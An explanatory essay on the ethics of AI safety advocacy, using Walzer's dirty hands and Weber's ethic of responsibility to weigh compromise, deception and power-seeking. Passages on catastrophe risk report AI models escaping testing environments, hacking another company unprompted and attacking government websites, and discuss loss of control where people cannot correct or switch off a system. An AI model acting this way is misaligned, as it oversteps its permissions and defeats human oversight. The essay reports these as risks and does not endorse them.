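# Dirty hands and the ethic of responsibility in AI safety advocacy

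## What choices do people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe face?

AI safety advocacy is work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Some advocates campaign in public. Others do research, work inside AI companies, give money or hold public office. Because they believe the stakes are so high, they face questions that political philosophers have long asked about rulers and revolutionaries, such as whether someone pursuing a good end may bargain with people who are doing harm, mislead the public, or take power that nobody offered. Two modern writers, Michael Walzer and Max Weber, have shaped the discussion. Walzer's theory of "dirty hands" concerns leaders who do wrong in order to do right. Weber contrasted acting on principle with acting as someone who must answer for the results.

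### The people concerned

Advocates disagree about whether anyone should be building more advanced AI. Campaigners for a halt think nobody should, at least for now. They include four American nonprofits that sued AI companies in November 2026: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes them as online safety and consumer advocacy groups, and extinction is only one of their worries. Public Citizen put bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline of its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

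Some people who fear what advanced AI could become work at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy after about seven years and joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In an essay on the move, he distinguishes "capability restraint", which means slowing or stopping frontier development, from "safety progress", which means learning how to make advanced systems safe. Campaigners for a halt work on restraint, and they have a fair reason to do so from outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith acknowledges those incentives but wants both kinds of work, because he thinks someone has to use the time gained from a pause to work on safety. He adds that people inside a company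 can also support restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger or backing regulation.

Some founders also give safety as a reason for building AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started out as a biologist and entered AI in 2014 hoping that it would speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls working on the technology's risks as early as 2016 and wondering whether to be in the field at all. Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it. He argues that when many actors can build powerful systems, it matters a great deal how each of them does so. One objection is that a careful builder still adds a competitor to the race. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but sides with Anthropic, because he feels worse about the industry he imagines without the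 company than the one with it. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. His view rests on an intuition about a world nobody can observe, and a campaigner with the opposite intuition has about as much evidence for it.

Donors decide which of these people can afford to do the work. Carlsmith joined and later led a team at Open Philanthropy that examined the beliefs behind the funder's spending on AI. One early summary of those beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted an outsider who distrusted the staff to be able to read its reasoning and either be persuaded or identify the mistake. Money spent on this work can't be spent on other causes. Carlsmith remembers a dinner with colleagues who made grants in global health and were facing a decision that would determine whether particular children lived. It reminded him that the money for his own work was not going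 to help children like these.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that such models share human values. It is debatable whether these officials are AI safety advocates in the full sense, because most of their complaints concern self-harm and violence among users. But they are asking courts for some of what advocates want, and unlike most advocates, they hold public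 office.

### Why they expect catastrophe, and how likely they think it

The central fear is that people will lose control of AI. Frontier companies are trying to build systems that match human abilities across the board and can carry out long tasks without supervision. If such a system pursued aims that people did not intend, and people could no longer correct it or switch it off, the loss of control could be permanent. Carlsmith describes two ways this might happen. A model might disobey its makers' instructions, or it might follow them faithfully and still do terrible damage because the instructions had a flaw that nobody noticed until a very capable system acted on them. He gives some weight to the argument that disobedience accounts for most of the danger.

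Using AI to develop AI adds to the worry. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of its development work to its own models, and says that the trend, taken far enough, leads to "recursive self-improvement", in which a system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic accepts that this might raise the risk of humans losing control, since any weakness in how people secure, monitor or train such systems would matter much more. It also says that the outcome is not inevitable. Other feared catastrophes don't require AI to turn against people. A terrorist could use a model to make a biological weapon, and a government could use one to entrench its power.

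Some of the evidence is already concrete. Swenson reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own, and the plaintiffs in the November suit cite models that escaped their testing environments and attacked government websites. These incidents make it hard to claim that AI systems always do what their operators want. But they are far less serious than human extinction, and an advocate still needs to argue that this kind of behavior could lead to it.

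People who accept that argument differ over how much it can justify. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". This is one person's judgement about a loosely described outcome, and Amodei elsewhere rejects the idea that the odds are fixed, so it is best read as an estimate that could change depending on what people do. Carlsmith thinks he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders, and expects that he ranks it higher than they do relative to other threats, such as AI-powered authoritarianism. People within the companies therefore disagree, as the companies and their critics do, about which catastrophe to fear as well as how likely one is.

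Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 4 expects 250 times as much harm as someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000. The two may agree on every moral principle and still reach opposite conclusions about what they are allowed to do. An advocate who breaks a rule because of the danger is therefore relying on a forecast as well as a moral view.

In November 2026 the dispute reached a stock-market filing and a courtroom. On 10 November Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic based its finding on its overall pace and on what it expects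 from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Meeting the threshold is an early warning and does not mean that disaster is close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. On 12 November the four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' own leaders.

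### Compromise, deception and power

Compromising means accepting, or even helping along, something one believes is wrong in order to achieve something better. A researcher who thinks a frontier company makes the world more dangerous may take a job there anyway because the safety work needs doing. Carlsmith would not rule this out. He says that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, that would not settle whether he should work there, as long as his own work did good. Others will think that everyone who helps run the company shares responsibility for its harm.

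Deception includes lies, as well as silences and soft phrasings that leave people with a false picture. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October share prospectus, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. The charge is open to dispute, because Zinner quotes a warning from the November version that an ordinary company would be unlikely to give its investors. It says Anthropic "may lose visibility" into parts of its own work, in ways that people might find hard to understand or control. Campaigners can face the opposite temptation, to sound more certain of doom than they are because certainty gets attention.

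Gathering power means gaining the ability to decide things for other people, whether through a company, a budget, a government post or control of the strongest models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and they and the employees can together overrule the Long Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. A person who fears a reckless race might welcome this, expecting ordinary shareholders to push for speed. But everyone else then has to trust the founders' judgement, with little means of removing them if it turns out to be bad.

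People often face these choices together. The researcher who takes the company job may do it partly for the influence, and may have to stay quiet about some things to keep it.

### Four ways to judge a broken promise

Moral philosophers have several general theories of when a good end can justify a bad act, and a small example can show how they differ. Nora promises a friend, an engineer, that she will not repeat what he is about to tell her. He then admits that he faked a safety test on a dam. He refuses to come forward, and if Nora keeps her word, the dam may fail. H is the harm she expects if she stays silent. C is the harm of telling the authorities, which includes her friend's disgrace and the damage to people's trust in promises.

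Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best results, so Nora should tell whenever H is greater than C, even slightly. This seems clearly right if a town lies below the dam. But if only a field does, and the flooded crops would be worth slightly more than the friendship, many people feel that the theory gives too little weight to her promise. Consequentialists usually reply that C is larger than it looks, because everyone is worse off when people break their promises whenever a new calculation favors it.

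Deontology holds that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than their results. On this view, Nora's promise binds her even if breaking it would lead to a somewhat better outcome. A strict deontologist would say she must keep silent whatever H is, which is very hard to accept once the town is in danger. Many deontologists are less strict. Some would say her duty to protect life outweighs her duty to her friend, and others that a promise cannot oblige anyone to conceal a deadly fault, so hers never covered this secret.

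Threshold deontology is the view that moral prohibitions hold until the harm of keeping them passes some very high level. Call that level T, and suppose it is far above C. Threshold deontologists and consequentialists agree that Nora should keep quiet when H is below C and tell when H is above T. They disagree when H is between C and T. For example, suppose C is 1 and T is 100. If silence would do 10 units of harm, a consequentialist would say Nora should speak, while a threshold deontologist would say that speaking would be wrong even though it would do more good.

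Uncertainty makes the threshold harder to apply. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the dam fails, and that failure would do 500 units of harm. The expected harm is 50, which is under the threshold, but the harm if the dam failed would be far over it. A threshold deontologist has to decide which of these to compare with the threshold. The question is pressing for people worried about AI because the catastrophe they fear would be enormous and its probability is disputed.

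Under virtue ethics, which starts from character, Nora should do what an honest, loyal, brave and sensible person would do in her place, and how she does it matters too. Such a person would probably go back to her friend first, urge him to confess, and warn him that she will speak if he does not. She would not enjoy his downfall or the credit for saving the town. The theory is less helpful when virtues conflict, as loyalty and courage do here, and Nora must then rely heavily on practical judgement.

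Suppose Nora tells, and is right to. She may still have wronged her friend, and may owe him something. Walzer's theory of dirty hands addresses that possibility, but he had in mind politicians, who act for a whole community and whose decisions can lead to deaths. Weber, too, was writing about politics as a calling. Later writers have applied the idea of dirty hands to medicine, law, policing and business. There are few direct applications to AI, such as a 2023 article on AI ethicists, so most of what the theory implies for a campaigner, a donor or a company researcher has to be inferred by analogy with politicians. The analogy is imperfect because a president who lies or bargains for the public good can at least appeal to having been elected, and most AI safety advocates can't.

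## What is the problem of dirty hands?

The modern discussion of dirty hands starts from *Political Action* (1973), an article in which the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a politician can choose the act with the best results, be right to choose it, and still be guilty of a moral wrong. Walzer thought that nobody can govern innocently. He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently and says that his own hands are dirty up to the elbows.

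Michael Walzer joined an argument among philosophers about the rules of war. Thomas Nagel feared that a person might have to choose between upholding an important principle and preventing a disaster, and do wrong either way. R. B. Brandt thought that careful calculation would always show which choice was right. R. M. Hare suggested that people who feel caught in such a dilemma are relying on simple precepts from their upbringing, and that better moral thinking would resolve it. Walzer agreed with Nagel that the dilemma is real. But he also thought that a politician who faces it often ought to break the principle, and he wanted to know what that does to a good person.

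### The ward boss and the bombs

In Walzer's milder example, an honest candidate deserves to win an election but needs the votes that a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser, can deliver. In return, the boss wants a corrupt arrangement over school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate hates the idea and puts off his aides when they raise it.

Walzer does not find the candidate's reluctance very interesting if bargaining with this man merely makes him feel unclean. But the candidate may have better reasons. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he would never make such a deal. He may suspect he wants the office more than the reforms, or worry deals like this will leave him unable to carry the reforms out. Or he may think the deal is dishonest and therefore wrong.

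Walzer thinks the candidate should make the deal if enough depends on the election. By running, the candidate committed himself to everyone who thinks the election important, and he owes it to them to try seriously to win. Walzer also expects him to feel guilty afterwards if he is a good man, meaning that he will believe he *is* guilty, not just feel bad.

Because most people are used to political deals, Walzer adds a harsher case. A politician wins office on a promise to end a long colonial war that he has always opposed. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds the city under a terrorist campaign. His side has captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. Officials ask the politician to authorise torture. He believes that torture is always wrong, and often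 said so during his campaign, but he authorises it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer concludes that the politician did what a leader in his position should do and also committed a moral crime.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Walzer does not number his premises, but the paradox in both stories comes from four claims:

1. Some kinds of act, such as torture and corrupt bargaining, are wrong in themselves, and good results do not stop them from being wrong.
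2. Sometimes a person ought, on the whole, to do an act of one of these kinds, because refusing would be much worse.
3. A person who knowingly does wrong is guilty of it.
4. A person who does what he ought to do, on the whole, is not guilty of anything in doing it.

These claims contradict each other when applied to the leader who orders torture. He is guilty because he has knowingly done something wrong, but he is also not guilty because he has done what he ought to do. Each claim is plausible on its own, but at least one must be false.

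Much of the debate is about which claim to give up. Utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with how well everyone fares, deny that an act can be wrong if its results are good enough. Absolutists think that nothing can justify certain acts, so they deny that the leader ought to order torture. Walzer denies that people who do what they ought to do are always innocent.

### What utilitarians say, and Walzer's answers

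A utilitarian would describe the candidate and the leader as good men who made a hard decision well. Walzer considers three defenses of that description.

The simplest approach is to judge each act alone, by the options, evidence and likely results at the time. On this view, the leader may make a terrible mistake, but he cannot commit a crime if he weighs everything carefully and in good faith. If he had learned from childhood to decide this way, he would not even have inhibitions to overcome. Walzer thinks this is a very improbable picture of moral life, because people share rules, run up against them, and have to explain themselves to one another when they break them.

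A more careful utilitarian accepts rules but treats them as summaries of earlier calculations. "Do not torture" reflects the fact that torture has nearly always done more harm than good. The rule saves effort in ordinary cases and is a warning to think again in unusual ones. On this view, someone who thinks again and rightly breaks the rule has nothing to feel guilty about. He might even be proud of acting, since many people in his place would only have worried.

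Walzer replies that people rarely feel proud in such cases, and that they do not defend themselves as if they had merely departed from a rule of thumb. They offer excuses as well as justifications, a distinction he takes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. An excuse typically admits a fault, while a justification typically denies there was one. A father who shouts at his son might say "I was exhausted", which is an excuse, or "he was about to run into the road", which is a justification.

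Walzer finds both an excuse and a justification in Hamlet's line to his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." Hamlet excuses his cruelty by pleading that he has no choice, and justifies it by claiming a kind purpose. He does not claim that this purpose stops him from being cruel. Walzer thinks that people who break moral rules for good reasons usually talk like this, and he is probably right. A utilitarian can still answer that they are confused, and that a good enough justification leaves nothing to excuse.

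Hare's kind of utilitarian goes further and thinks guilt is useful. People often calculate badly, so they do better, on average, if they value the rules somewhat too highly and feel guilty about breaking them. Someone who does will wait until disaster is close and almost certain before breaking a rule.

Walzer objects that a leader who thinks his guilt is merely useful has no reason to believe he is guilty, so the more fully he accepts the theory, the less guilt he is likely to feel. There is also something unpleasant about encouraging his guilt, because it means encouraging a man to suffer whom the utilitarian considers innocent.

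Walzer uses a firing squad to show when guilt is misplaced and when it is not. An officer loads some of the rifles with blanks, so that no member of the squad knows whether he is really an executioner. If the execution is justified, the men may still feel like murderers because the inhibition against killing is so strong, and it is good if the blanks ease that feeling. Now suppose that one man correctly believes the prisoner is innocent but joins the squad for some overriding reason. If he cares much about the prisoner's innocence, he will know that he is guilty, and the chance that he fired a blank will not comfort him.

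The example answers Hare well, because it shows that some guilt rests on a belief about what one has done and is more than a helpful reflex. But it does not show that the belief is true. Walzer asks his readers to assume that taking part was wrong, and a utilitarian who thinks the overriding reason was good enough will reject that assumption.

In a footnote, Walzer discusses another view, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that the leader feels guilty only because he doesn't yet know whether the torture will save anyone. If it does, history has justified him and he can stop feeling guilty. Walzer answers that "history has no powers of absolution", though the victims might forgive the leader when they see a happy result. He adds that actual outcomes have many causes and may depend a great deal on luck.

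### Nielsen and the lesser evil

The philosopher Kai Nielsen rejects Walzer's account. His *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007) asks whether people who take horrible measures to avoid even worse evils are guilty of moral crimes. According to C. A. J. Coady's summary in *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen thinks that when every option is evil, a person should choose the least evil one and does no wrong by choosing it. She may well feel guilty, but that does not make her guilty.

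A person can feel guilty without being guilty. A careful driver who kills a child that runs in front of the car may feel guilty for years, and friends will rightly tell him that he isn't guilty. So a defender of dirty hands needs an argument that does not rest on how the leader feels.

Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, offers an argument for dirty hands that starts from the victim. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Even if turning the trolley is permissible, the person on the side track had a right not to be killed and did nothing to lose it. The reason for killing him is that five others will live, which has nothing to do with his right. Eggert concludes that he still has that right when the bystander overrides it, so she wrongs him even though she is permitted to act.

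Some philosophers reply that he never had such a right. They hold that people have only a right not to be killed without sufficient justification, and that killing him was sufficiently justified. Eggert objects that we would then have to work out what we may do to people before we could know what rights they had, so their rights could not help us decide how to treat them.

If Eggert is right, the bystander owes something afterwards. This is a moral remainder, meaning the guilt, debt or duty of repair that survives a justified breach of a moral rule. For Eggert, it can include a duty to apologise, compensate or otherwise address the wrong. In *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution*, De Wijze cites a similar idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a justification does not cancel the reasons against an act. Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who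 breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations.

But a debt does not prove that anyone has done wrong. Joel Feinberg, another American philosopher, imagined a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into a stranger's cabin, eating the food and burning the furniture. Most people think the hiker should pay the owner, but few would call the hiker guilty. Nielsen could accept every debt on Eggert's list and say they are all like the hiker's. Eggert would have to reply that killing someone is a much more serious breach than burning a chair, and that no payment to the victim's family settles it. That seems right about killing, but less clearly right about the candidate's deal. Eggert's argument therefore supports a duty of repair more strongly than it supports guilt, and Eggert takes no position on whether people with dirty hands deserve blame.

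### The absolutist's refusal

Absolutists avoid the paradox by holding that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. If torture is one of them, the leader must not order it, and he has nothing to feel guilty about if he refuses. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all held views of this kind, usually about a short list of acts such as intentionally killing the innocent. The difficulty is that the people in the apartment buildings may die if the leader refuses.

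Alan Donagan, who defended an absolutist reading of Jewish and Christian morality, tried to show that it is less rigid than Walzer supposed. McConnell (1981), in *Moral Absolutism and the Problem of Hard Cases*, examines his treatment of the ward boss. Donagan thought the candidate may make the deal as long as he does not endanger anyone, for example by agreeing to lax school inspections. He argued that although it is wrong to start corrupting people, one may use corruption to defend oneself against corruption that others have begun.

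McConnell finds this unconvincing, with good reason. The candidate is trying to do good for his constituents, and Donagan himself holds that nobody may promote other people's welfare by forbidden means. The deal is also unfair to honest contractors and to the community that pays for the schools, so they lose by it as well as the corrupt bosses.

Donagan also deals with hard cases by separating the act from the person. He discusses two English sailors who, starving and lost at sea, killed and ate a seventeen-year-old boy. Donagan says the killing was wrong but the sailors were hardly to blame, because their circumstances were so extreme. In effect, he denies that everyone who knowingly does wrong is guilty of it. This response is humane, but it treats the sailors' situation as an excuse. In his view they still should not have killed the boy, whereas Walzer thinks his leader should give the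 order.

Absolutists have a stronger argument when they question the bomb story itself. Henry Shue, a longstanding opponent of torture, once conceded that it might be permissible in an extreme case. Coady reports that Shue later withdrew this, calling such stories "dreamland" because they distract from how torture works in the real world.

A real case from Germany supports his caution. In September 2002, Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy. Eggert recounts that four days later Gäfgen was in custody and would not say where the boy was, and Wolfgang Daschner, Frankfurt's deputy police chief, ordered officers to threaten him with torture. Daschner feared that the boy's life was in immediate danger, but Gäfgen had already killed him. The case shows that an official can sincerely believe he faces Walzer's choice when he does not, though it doesn't prove that nobody could ever face it.

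### Is the idea a contradiction?

Many philosophers think dirty hands are logically impossible, because no act can be both right and wrong. De Wijze (2022), in *Are ‘Dirty Hands’ Possible?*, distinguishes two versions of this objection.

One objection to the idea of dirty hands comes from deontic logic, which studies how statements about what people ought to do fit together. In its usual form, the argument starts with a leader who ought to protect the city and ought not to torture, but cannot do both. If he ought to do each, it seems that he ought to do both. But nobody is obliged to do the impossible, so it is false that he ought to do both. The critic concludes from this contradiction that one of the two duties was never real. A defender can reject one of the steps, such as the move from "he ought to do each" to "he ought to do both".

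The other version is about final verdicts. Once the leader has weighed everything that matters, there is one answer to what he ought to do. If he ought to order the torture, the critic sees no sense in which ordering it is wrong.

De Wijze admits he has no conclusive reply to either argument. He thinks the theoretical dispute is a stalemate and that experience should settle it, since people who face these choices often feel a special kind of remorse that fits the idea of justified wrongdoing. This will not persuade Nielsen, who already accepts that people feel this remorse but denies that it is evidence of guilt. A better defence would explain how the leader's act can be both right and wrong without contradiction, and there are two main ways to do that.

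One way to explain dirty hands is to say that nonmoral reasons can override morality. Coady distinguishes the claim that morality is always relevant from the claim that it always overrides other reasons. A defender of dirty hands can accept the first claim and deny the second. On this view, a leader may face a case where torture is morally wrong but she ought to order it for a nonmoral reason, such as the survival of the state. Machiavelli may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that rulers must learn how not to be good.

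This view is consistent, but it may be false. Coady describes an argument in the Belsen concentration camp between Hanna Levy-Haas, who survived, and a fellow Marxist whom she called Professor K. The professor held that the need to survive had replaced morality in the camp. Levy-Haas understood him but disagreed, because she saw giving up one's principles to survive as a betrayal. It is also hard to see why the leader's reason should count as non-moral, since he wants to stop people from dying in their homes.

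The other response is to say that morality conflicts with itself. It includes respect for people's rights as well as concern for what happens to them, and in a bad enough situation nobody can satisfy both. Walzer later took this approach in his doctrine of supreme emergency, which he applied to threats to a whole community. Other writers say the conflict is between ordinary morality and the special duties of political office. Coady objects that a role has moral authority only because general morality supports it. A debt collector may not torture a debtor, even if that is the only way to recover the money, and a therapist may have to break a confidence to save a life.

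If the conflict is within morality, a defender still has to explain how the overridden duty can still matter. Eggert's account does this best. "Permissible" describes what the leader may do, all things considered, and "wrong" describes what he has done to the prisoner, who still had a right against it. These judgments are about different things, so they do not contradict each other. But this makes the claim less startling than the paradox as Coady states it, on which the whole act is both wrong and not wrong.

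Dirty hands differs from threshold deontology because someone with dirty hands has a wrong to answer for. A threshold deontologist who breaks a rule once the stakes pass the threshold may regret having had to do it, but she has done no wrong.

### Corruption, regret and realism

A corrupt candidate might make the same deal with the ward boss because he wants to be important. He does not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense, because nothing made it right for him to make the deal. Eggert limits the term to people who act to meet legitimate responsibilities rather than for personal gain. Observers often can't tell the two motives apart, and sometimes the politician can't either, since Walzer points out that politicians cannot serve the public without also serving themselves, because success brings them power and glory. It helps to imagine that the candidate would gain nothing from office and ask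 whether he would still need the deal. De Wijze recognises that if justified wrongdoing is impossible, talk of it gives an excuse to people who are simply doing evil.

Dirty hands involve doing wrong, not just feeling regret. St Augustine described a soldier who is sad about killing in a just war, but he did not think the soldier had done wrong. Walzer says that we may expect more than melancholy from a leader who has ordered torture. Much of what people dislike about politics is regrettable but not wrong, like the soldier's killing. Coady gives the example of a politician who appoints a competent minister from another party over a better-qualified colleague to hold a coalition together. The politician and the colleague are both disappointed, but the politician has done nothing immoral.

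Political realists also differ from Walzer over how morality applies to politics. Hans Morgenthau, an influential American realist, wanted to keep the two separate and thought realists should subordinate moral standards to political ones. Others have held that ethical standards do not apply between states at all. A leader who believed this might order the torture too, but without a deep sense of having done wrong, whereas Walzer's leader thinks he broke a rule against torture that applied to him.

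Aid agencies face a less familiar problem. Armed groups in refugee camps have taken food and medicine meant for civilians and used them to keep fighting. The agencies must either leave people who need them or stay and help prolong a war. Coady cites the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, who says these agencies have "spattered hands" because other people do the harm and the agencies do not intend it. The agencies may still bear some responsibility, but their role is different from ordering torture.

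These examples also bear on whether dirty hands require public office. Walzer thought that the problem was most dramatic in politics but allowed that it could arise in private life. *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands* (Zaibert 2023) argues that Walzer should have given that concession more weight. Anyone can face the dilemma at the centre of the article, and Zaibert is not persuaded that politicians have chosen it simply by entering politics. This seems right about the paradox, since none of the four claims mentions an office. But Walzer's candidate has a commitment to his supporters that helps to make the deal right, and a private person may have no such commitment.

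### A three-part test

Eggert requires that the act be necessary and that it remain wrong. De Wijze asks for a genuine dilemma, a violation of some moral value even in the best available choice, and serious mistreatment of people who can then fairly complain. These conditions suggest three questions to ask of anyone who claims to have dirty hands:

1. Is there a real wrong? Someone should have a fair complaint about the act itself, beyond finding it distasteful or being disappointed by it.
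2. Is there a real necessity? The act must be likely to prevent something much worse, and no acceptable alternative would do so.
3. Is there a remainder? The person must still have something to answer for afterwards, such as guilt, an apology or a duty to repair the damage.

If there is no real wrong, the person has made a hard choice but has clean hands. If there is a wrong but no necessity, the act is ordinary wrongdoing, however good the intentions. People who follow Nielsen will answer no to the third question whenever the act was necessary, at least if the remainder has to include guilt, but they can still use the other two questions.

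Walzer's own cases meet this test unevenly. The tortured prisoner has an obvious complaint, but the leader believes only that the prisoner probably knows where the bombs are, and torture may not make him tell the truth. The honest contractors have a smaller complaint against the candidate, and whether he needed the deal depends on how much was at stake in the election and whether he could have won without it. Coady adds that people who plead necessity should also try to change the circumstances that forced them into it, or their plea is unconvincing.

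The questions Walzer raised also apply to someone campaigning for a law on AI safety. Suppose she shares a platform with a senator whose other views she detests. She may hate doing it, but unless she helps him to harm someone, she has probably wronged nobody. Now suppose she has promised the senator's staff that she will expose his mistreatment of them, but he will vote for the law only if she keeps quiet. If she agrees, the staff have a real complaint against her. She can plead necessity only if the law would prevent something far worse, his vote would decide whether it passes, and she has no decent way to win his vote or find another. Even then, she has broken her promise and owes the staff an explanation and whatever help she can still give.

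## What did Max Weber mean by an ethic of responsibility?

In his lecture *Politics as Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber told an audience of students that people in politics can be moral in two very different ways. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction acts on principle and leaves the results to God or the world, while someone who follows an ethic of responsibility acts knowing they must answer for the foreseeable results. Walzer cited the lecture, with some reservations, when he wrote about dirty hands half a century later.

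### A lecture in revolutionary Munich

Weber spoke on 28 January 1919. Germany had lost the First World War less than three months earlier, and a revolution had ended the monarchy. Zaretsky, in *Max Weber*, describes Munich as the bloodiest place in the civil conflict that followed. Within a few months, revolutionaries overthrew the king who ruled the city, an assassin murdered the socialist prime minister who replaced him, and soldiers slaughtered supporters of the soviet republic that later took power. The murder and the slaughter happened after the lecture, but Weber already feared that a period of reaction would set in well within ten years.

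A student association had invited Weber, and he published the text that summer (Knoll, 2019, *Max Weber on Politics, Reason, and the Clash of Values*). In the German title, *Politik als Beruf*, the word *Beruf* means both "profession" and "calling".

Weber defined politics as striving for a share of power, or for influence over its distribution, among states or among groups within a state. He defined a state as a community that successfully claims the sole right to use physical force in a territory. This made him doubt that the rules of private life apply to politics. He argued that nobody expects the same commandments to cover a man's dealings with his wife, his greengrocer and his competitor, so it would be odd if politicians' reliance on power backed by violence made no difference to the ethical demands on them.

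### The two ethics

Weber's main example of an ethic of conviction, which older translations call an "ethic of ultimate ends", is the Sermon on the Mount, where Jesus tells his followers to turn the other cheek. Weber thought people who like to quote the sermon rarely see how much it demands. Its commands are unconditional, and a person has to accept all of them or none. She must not resist evil by force or even go on strike, because a strike compels people. She must also tell the truth whatever harm it does. A politician has nearly the opposite duty, since he is responsible if evil wins because he failed to resist it.

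An ethic of conviction can also be secular. Weber describes a syndicalist, a revolutionary who wants trade unions to overthrow capitalism. He would not care if you proved to him that his next action will strengthen the reactionaries and leave his own class worse off. He feels responsible only for keeping the protest against injustice alive. If the results are bad, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God for making people that way.

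Weber held that a responsible politician has to plan for the average person's failings, and agreed with the philosopher Fichte that he has no right to assume people are good. Suppose a finance minister designs a tax that would raise enough money if everyone reported their income honestly, but she knows that many people will not. When the money falls short, the tax cheats are to blame, but so is she, because she could see it coming.

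Weber warned that an ethic of conviction is not the same as irresponsibility, and that an ethic of responsibility is not the same as unprincipled opportunism. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction takes her duty to her principles very seriously, and the responsible politician still needs a cause to serve. Weber called the choice of cause a matter of faith, and thought it could be national, humanitarian, religious or something else.

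### Good ends and dubious means

Weber's case against pure conviction in politics starts from the premise that people often cannot achieve good ends without using morally doubtful or dangerous means and risking bad side effects. His colleague F. W. Förster believed that only good comes from good and only evil from evil. Weber replied that history and everyday experience show the opposite, and he called anyone who fails to see this a political infant. He added that religions grew out of the effort to explain why people suffer without deserving it.

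He also made the stronger claim that no ethics can establish when, or how far, a good end justifies a dangerous means. His example is the Zimmerwald group, revolutionary socialists who opposed the war. If they had to choose between peace now without a revolution and several more years of war followed by one, they would choose the war. Yet according to Weber, any trained socialist would have admitted that this revolution could not bring socialism and would only clear away what was left of feudalism and the old dynasties. Weber thought that even a firm socialist might reject an end that required more years of war, but he offered no way to work out how many years a revolution is worth.

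A strict believer in an ethic of conviction can be consistent by refusing every morally dangerous means. Weber accepted this logic and saw dignity in saints such as Francis of Assisi, who lived by it completely. But he complained that people who bring such principles into politics seldom keep to them.

### The last act of force

Weber had watched people preach love against violence and then call for one last violent deed to end all violence. German officers had made a similar promise before every offensive in the war, telling their men that it would be the last and would bring victory and peace.

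A principled person may come to accept violence because she believes that one act will end it forever, which makes almost any amount look small by comparison. She also has little practice in weighing consequences, because she never thought she should. Weber's own explanation is that such people cannot bear a world where good acts so often lead to bad results.

This observation about how people behave does not prove that every such promise is false, since some offensive really is the last. But the promise alone gives soldiers little reason to believe it. If officers make it before ten offensives in the same war, at least nine of the promises are untrue, and the soldiers hear much the same words each time.

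People who fear AI could easily make the same mistake. A founder might leave an AI company because he thinks the race to build advanced systems is reckless, then start his own and say that it has to win, because a careful winner could make sure nobody ever needed to race again. He might be right, but his rivals can say the same about themselves, and at most one of them will win. Or a campaigner who has always opposed coercion might come to think that sabotaging one data centre would stop the industry for good. Both need to explain why this step would be the last, and what they will do if it isn't.

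### Where the two ethics meet

Weber treats the two ethics as irreconcilable for most of his discussion, but near the end he says that they complete each other. If revolutionaries suddenly begin blaming a stupid world for the results of their actions, he says, he will suspect nine out of ten of being windbags who do not understand what they are taking on. He is moved instead by a mature person who truly feels responsible for the consequences and who at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Martin Luther is said to have spoken these words when he refused to withdraw his teachings before the emperor in 1521. Weber thought that anyone who is not spiritually dead could end up in this position, and that only someone who combines the two ethics can have a calling for politics.

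Suppose a health minister has spent years making deals she disliked to keep hospitals open. The prime minister now offers her a much larger budget if she will turn an unpopular minority away from those hospitals. She considers the consequences of refusing, including the loss of lives the money would have saved, and she refuses. Unlike the syndicalist, she has weighed the consequences and accepts that she is partly responsible for them. She is not an opportunist either, because there is something she will not trade. Her convictions are the reason she cared about the hospitals, and they also limit what she will do to support them.

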